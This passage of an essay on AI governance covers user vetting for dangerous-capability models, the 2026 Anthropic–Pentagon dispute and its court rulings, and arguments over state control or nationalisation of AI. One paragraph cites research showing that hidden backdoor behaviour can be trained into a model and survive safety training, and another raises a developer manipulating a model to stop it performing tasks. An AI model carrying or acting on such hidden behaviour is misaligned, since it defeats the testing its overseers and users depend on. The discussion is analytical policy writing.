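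Poorer countries have fewer such options. Glasswing's named partners were nearly all in the United States, and even after the June expansion its new members came from just over 15 countries. A clinic elsewhere depends mostly on its software suppliers to pass on fixes. The events of June also gave foreign governments and companies a reason to distrust hosted American models, since Washington could cut off their access at once. Some will prefer an open-weight model that is a few months behind but nobody can take away, so heavy-handed restrictions may increase demand for the models that are hardest to control.

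Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' requests and answers for 30 days, and its staff may need to read any that automated checks flag. A hospital's security logs can contain patients' names, so even a defensive investigation may mean sending sensitive data to an outside company. Anthropic grants some exemptions and is developing a system that would keep the data on infrastructure the customer controls, but it isn't generally available yet. The identity checks also create records of who defends which systems, which would be useful to a spy.

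No check will catch every bad applicant. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the company does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse. Reviewers can also reject honest applicants. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply, 100 of them want to attack someone, and reviewers reject 90% of the attackers and 5% of the honest applicants. They would admit 10 attackers and turn away 495 honest applicants.

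Those 10 attackers would be about one in 940 of the approved users, a much smaller share than among the applicants. But Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. This is fair to a defender who forgot a document, but it also gives attackers more chances. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who applied ten times would have a 65% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a good reviewer would become more suspicious each time, so the company should at least keep records of failed applications and compare them.

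In their descriptions of these programmes, Anthropic and OpenAI don't report how many applicants they have rejected or how many approved users they have later caught misusing a model. Outsiders can see that vetted defenders have repaired software, but without those numbers they can't tell how well the vetting keeps attackers out. Publishing the numbers would reveal little to attackers.

Insiders are a harder problem because they pass the checks honestly. Bruce Ivins had the right job, training and clearance. Many of the scientists in Anthropic's September misuse report would also have strong credentials on an application. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic disrupted their work voluntarily and that no law would have required it to.

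Vetting has to continue after approval. An AI developer could give a laboratory access only for a named project, and review that access if a team approved for vaccine research began asking how to make a virus spread more easily. The reviewers need to understand the science.

The worst biological attacks would do far more harm than most cyberattacks, so the two fields need different amounts of checking. A two-day check is about right for Defense Access, and the hospital should get the benefit of the doubt. A slower, more expert review is justified for a short list of dangerous biological tasks. But making a vaccine researcher wait months for an answer also harms public safety, so developers who impose such a review should pay for enough reviewers to keep the wait short.

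## Should governments control advanced AI as they control nuclear weapons?

AI companies vet users and so decide what a hospital or an unknown user may do with a model. In early 2026, Anthropic also tried to limit what the US military could do with its models, and the government replied that no company should have that power. Two widely read commentators defended the government's position by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which no state would let a company control.

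### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, said on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that the Pentagon agreed in the summer of 2024 to use Claude for classified work, such as analysing intelligence, and accepted limits on that use. A year later, the Trump administration expanded the arrangement to as much as $200 million and kept the limits.

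One limit on the military's use of Claude prohibited *lethal autonomous warfare*, in which a weapon finds, tracks and kills a target without human intervention. Another prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. The military could still use Claude for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

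In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. As Ball explains, many phone apps sell their users' locations, and government agencies can legally buy the data. Until recently they had too few analysts to study more than a small number of people closely, but AI could do the work of millions of analysts. A promise to obey the law would therefore still allow much of what most people would call mass surveillance.

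The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights. It also feared losing a tool in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. If his account is right, the concern was reasonable, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for the company to answer a call.

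On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would name Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. The formal designation a few days later covered only national security systems. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

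OpenAI meanwhile reached an agreement in principle with the Pentagon. According to Ball, the agreement relied on technical safeguards, such as a model that could refuse to help with domestic mass surveillance. If those safeguards worked, they would restrain the military more directly than Anthropic's contract had.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company in California. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

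On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for its view that Claude posed a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

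The judges' worry has some basis. Although Anthropic can't alter a model once the military has it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, tests can miss hidden behaviour. Anthropic's researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can train such behaviour into a model and that standard safety training may not remove it. Any AI company could do this, so there is good reason to test every model and keep more than one supplier. The danger is only weak grounds for singling out the company that argued about its contract in public.

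The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, although Lin struck down the broader bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*, reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

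The Pentagon has mostly moved away from Anthropic's Claude. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it was about to finish moving classified work off Claude, with a target of October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Yet the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, the month after the designation.

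### The case for state control

Ben Thompson put the nuclear comparison at the centre of the dispute in his essay "Anthropic and Alignment", quoted in Gruber (2026). Thompson argues that some capabilities change what a country is free to do. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. If AI becomes that important, he argues, a company that controls it will have "a power base that potentially rivals the U.S. military". He says Anthropic would then have to accept a subservient position, and that if it refused, the government would either destroy the company or remove Amodei.

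Thompson grants that current models are nowhere near that powerful, but he points out that nobody has argued more loudly than Amodei that they are on course to be. The criticism is fair. Amodei has compared selling AI chips to selling nuclear weapons, so he can hardly expect the government to treat him as an ordinary software supplier.

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, argues that a state needs a monopoly on force because a government that a private militia can defeat can't enforce laws or protect anyone. He thinks that if AI becomes far more capable than people and still obeys its makers, Amodei, Altman and a few others could rule as "warlords", with elected governments beneath them. He expects any state to try to seize control before that happens, and he advises AI companies to submit.

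Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a related case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote, "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." He expected the government to take charge of the most advanced AI within a few years, probably through something like defence contracting rather than an outright seizure.

These arguments don't depend on whether Hegseth behaved well. If AI could decide a war, a company head should not have a veto over how the country uses it, because voters can't remove him. Even critics of the Pentagon accept part of this argument. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel says he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms if he had been defense secretary. He would also refuse to let Elon Musk reserve the right to cut off Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, during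 a war Congress had not authorised. Ball thinks private firms probably shouldn't set such terms for the military.

But Thompson and Smith mostly predict what a threatened state will do, and a prediction doesn't show that the state would be right, just as a government's strong incentives to silence newspapers don't justify censorship. The appeal to democracy is a better argument, but it supports control by Congress more than control by Hegseth. Gruber, who reads Thompson as arguing against rule by corporations, notes that Congress was absent from the affair. Hegseth set the "any lawful use" policy in a memo. If elected representatives should decide how the military uses AI, Congress could pass a law on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and neither Hegseth nor Amodei would make the decision.

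### Property and competition

Ball objects mainly to the punishment. In his essay "Clawed", which Smith quotes, he says the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract and explained why. Instead, its message to every company was "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He considers this an attack on private property, and on EconTalk he compared Hegseth's broadest threat to sanctions against a foreign enemy. The punishment could also harm American companies abroad. Ball says foreign customers trust Microsoft partly because it is separate from the US government, and distrust large Chinese technology companies because they see those companies as tools of the Chinese military.

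Property rights alone can't settle the question, because governments sometimes take property for defence. But Ball's argument does support setting conditions on such takings, such as a clear law, a real need, compensation and a chance to object first. Anthropic had no chance to object before the February bans, and Lin found that this violated its constitutional right to due process.

Patel replies to Thompson that the nuclear comparison assumes a single supplier. If only one company could build the bomb, it would have enormous power over the government, but Anthropic has about half a dozen competitors. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, which mostly supports Patel. But Ball says that in March Claude was the only large language model available on classified systems, and replacing it took about seven months, which is a long time in a war. The Pentagon could have avoided much of this problem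 by using two suppliers from the start.

Patel concedes that if one company gained an insurmountable lead and might take over the world, it should not remain in private hands. He and Thompson therefore disagree more about how competitive the industry will be than about principle. The evidence from 2026 favours Patel, since OpenAI matched much of Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks. This could change if AI speeds up AI research so much that the leading company gets far ahead.

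### The state is also dangerous

AI could make a government dangerous to its own citizens in a way that nuclear weapons do not. A government could use AI to find out who attended a protest, and it already has the police, prisons and army to act on that information. Patel estimates that an AI model could examine a frame from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds for about $30 billion a year. If the price of a given level of AI keeps falling tenfold each year, as he assumes, the same surveillance would cost about $300 million a year two years later.

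The law offers limited protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, so Patel's claim that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with companies is slightly too strong. But agencies have continued to buy location data from brokers. Patel also notes that the National Security Agency once used a law about "relevant" records to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, so what a promise of lawful use allows depends on who interprets the law.

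AI could also replace people who might refuse an order. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. A president may have sole authority to order a nuclear launch, but still needs people to carry it out. Perfectly obedient AI systems would let a ruler or company head exercise power without needing people's cooperation.

The right number of organisations to hold a capability depends on the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has an independent 5% chance of trying to abuse it. With five holders instead of one, the chance that at least one tries rises from 5% to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). If the capability is making a plague, one attempt may be enough for a catastrophe, so fewer holders are safer. But if the danger is that someone seizes power, the other four holders may be able to stop the one who tries,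 and the chance that all five try is only about 0.00003% (0.05⁵). Real companies and governments influence each other, so the chance that all five try would be higher, and one holder might win before the others could react. Still, a monopoly that makes sense for bombs or dangerous biology could be a serious mistake for general-purpose AI.

### Four kinds of control

People who want AI under state control may mean very different things.

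| Kind of control | What the government decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public rules | What all companies must do or avoid | The EU's AI Act |
| Power to block a release | Whether customers get a particular model | The US export restrictions of June 2026 |
| Compelled supply | Whom a company must serve, and perhaps on what terms | Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act |
| Nationalisation | Who owns and runs the technology | US fissile material from 1946 to 1964 |

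If an AI capability could kill as many people as a bomb, the government has a strong case for public rules and for a power to block its release. Neither requires the government to own a tool that millions of people use for ordinary work. The state can keep its monopoly on force through licensing, without owning every weapon. Federal law, for example, allows Americans to own a tank with a working main gun if the government approves and registers the gun, contrary to Smith's claim that they can't own one.

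Forcing a company to supply the government is harder to justify. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and the government has since used it to put its own orders ahead of other customers'. That is reasonable when a country urgently needs something that only one company can provide, but Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". Making a developer supply a model for a use it considers unsafe is also different from making a factory deliver shells it already produces. Lin noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

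Nationalisation goes much further, and the history of nuclear technology supports it less than one might expect. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the only legal owner of fissile material. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel too. The government kept ownership of nuclear weapons, although contractors did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and ran the wartime reactors at Hanford.

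A similar division for AI would put a military targeting system under public control and leave Claude and ChatGPT with their makers. The division would be less clear than the nuclear one, because it is hard to teach a model to program without also making it better at hacking. Governments would therefore have to regulate particular capabilities and uses of privately owned models.

Taking over a company would probably also require a new law. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. If one AI company gained the kind of lead that worries both Thompson and Patel, Congress should decide what happens to it, rather than the president alone.

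### Models that nobody can nationalise

Even if the US government took over every American AI company, people would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded, and Chinese companies could continue to release more. Nationalisation might stop a company from rivalling the state, but it would do little to stop an attacker with a good enough model on his own computer. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would do more against that attacker, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

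Open-weight models also limit what Anthropic can achieve by refusing. Patel expects that by 2028 they will be good enough to monitor camera feeds, so a government could conduct mass surveillance without any company's consent. He therefore wants laws and norms against such surveillance, like the norm against using nuclear weapons that developed after the Second World War. A law would be harder to get than a contract clause, but it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.
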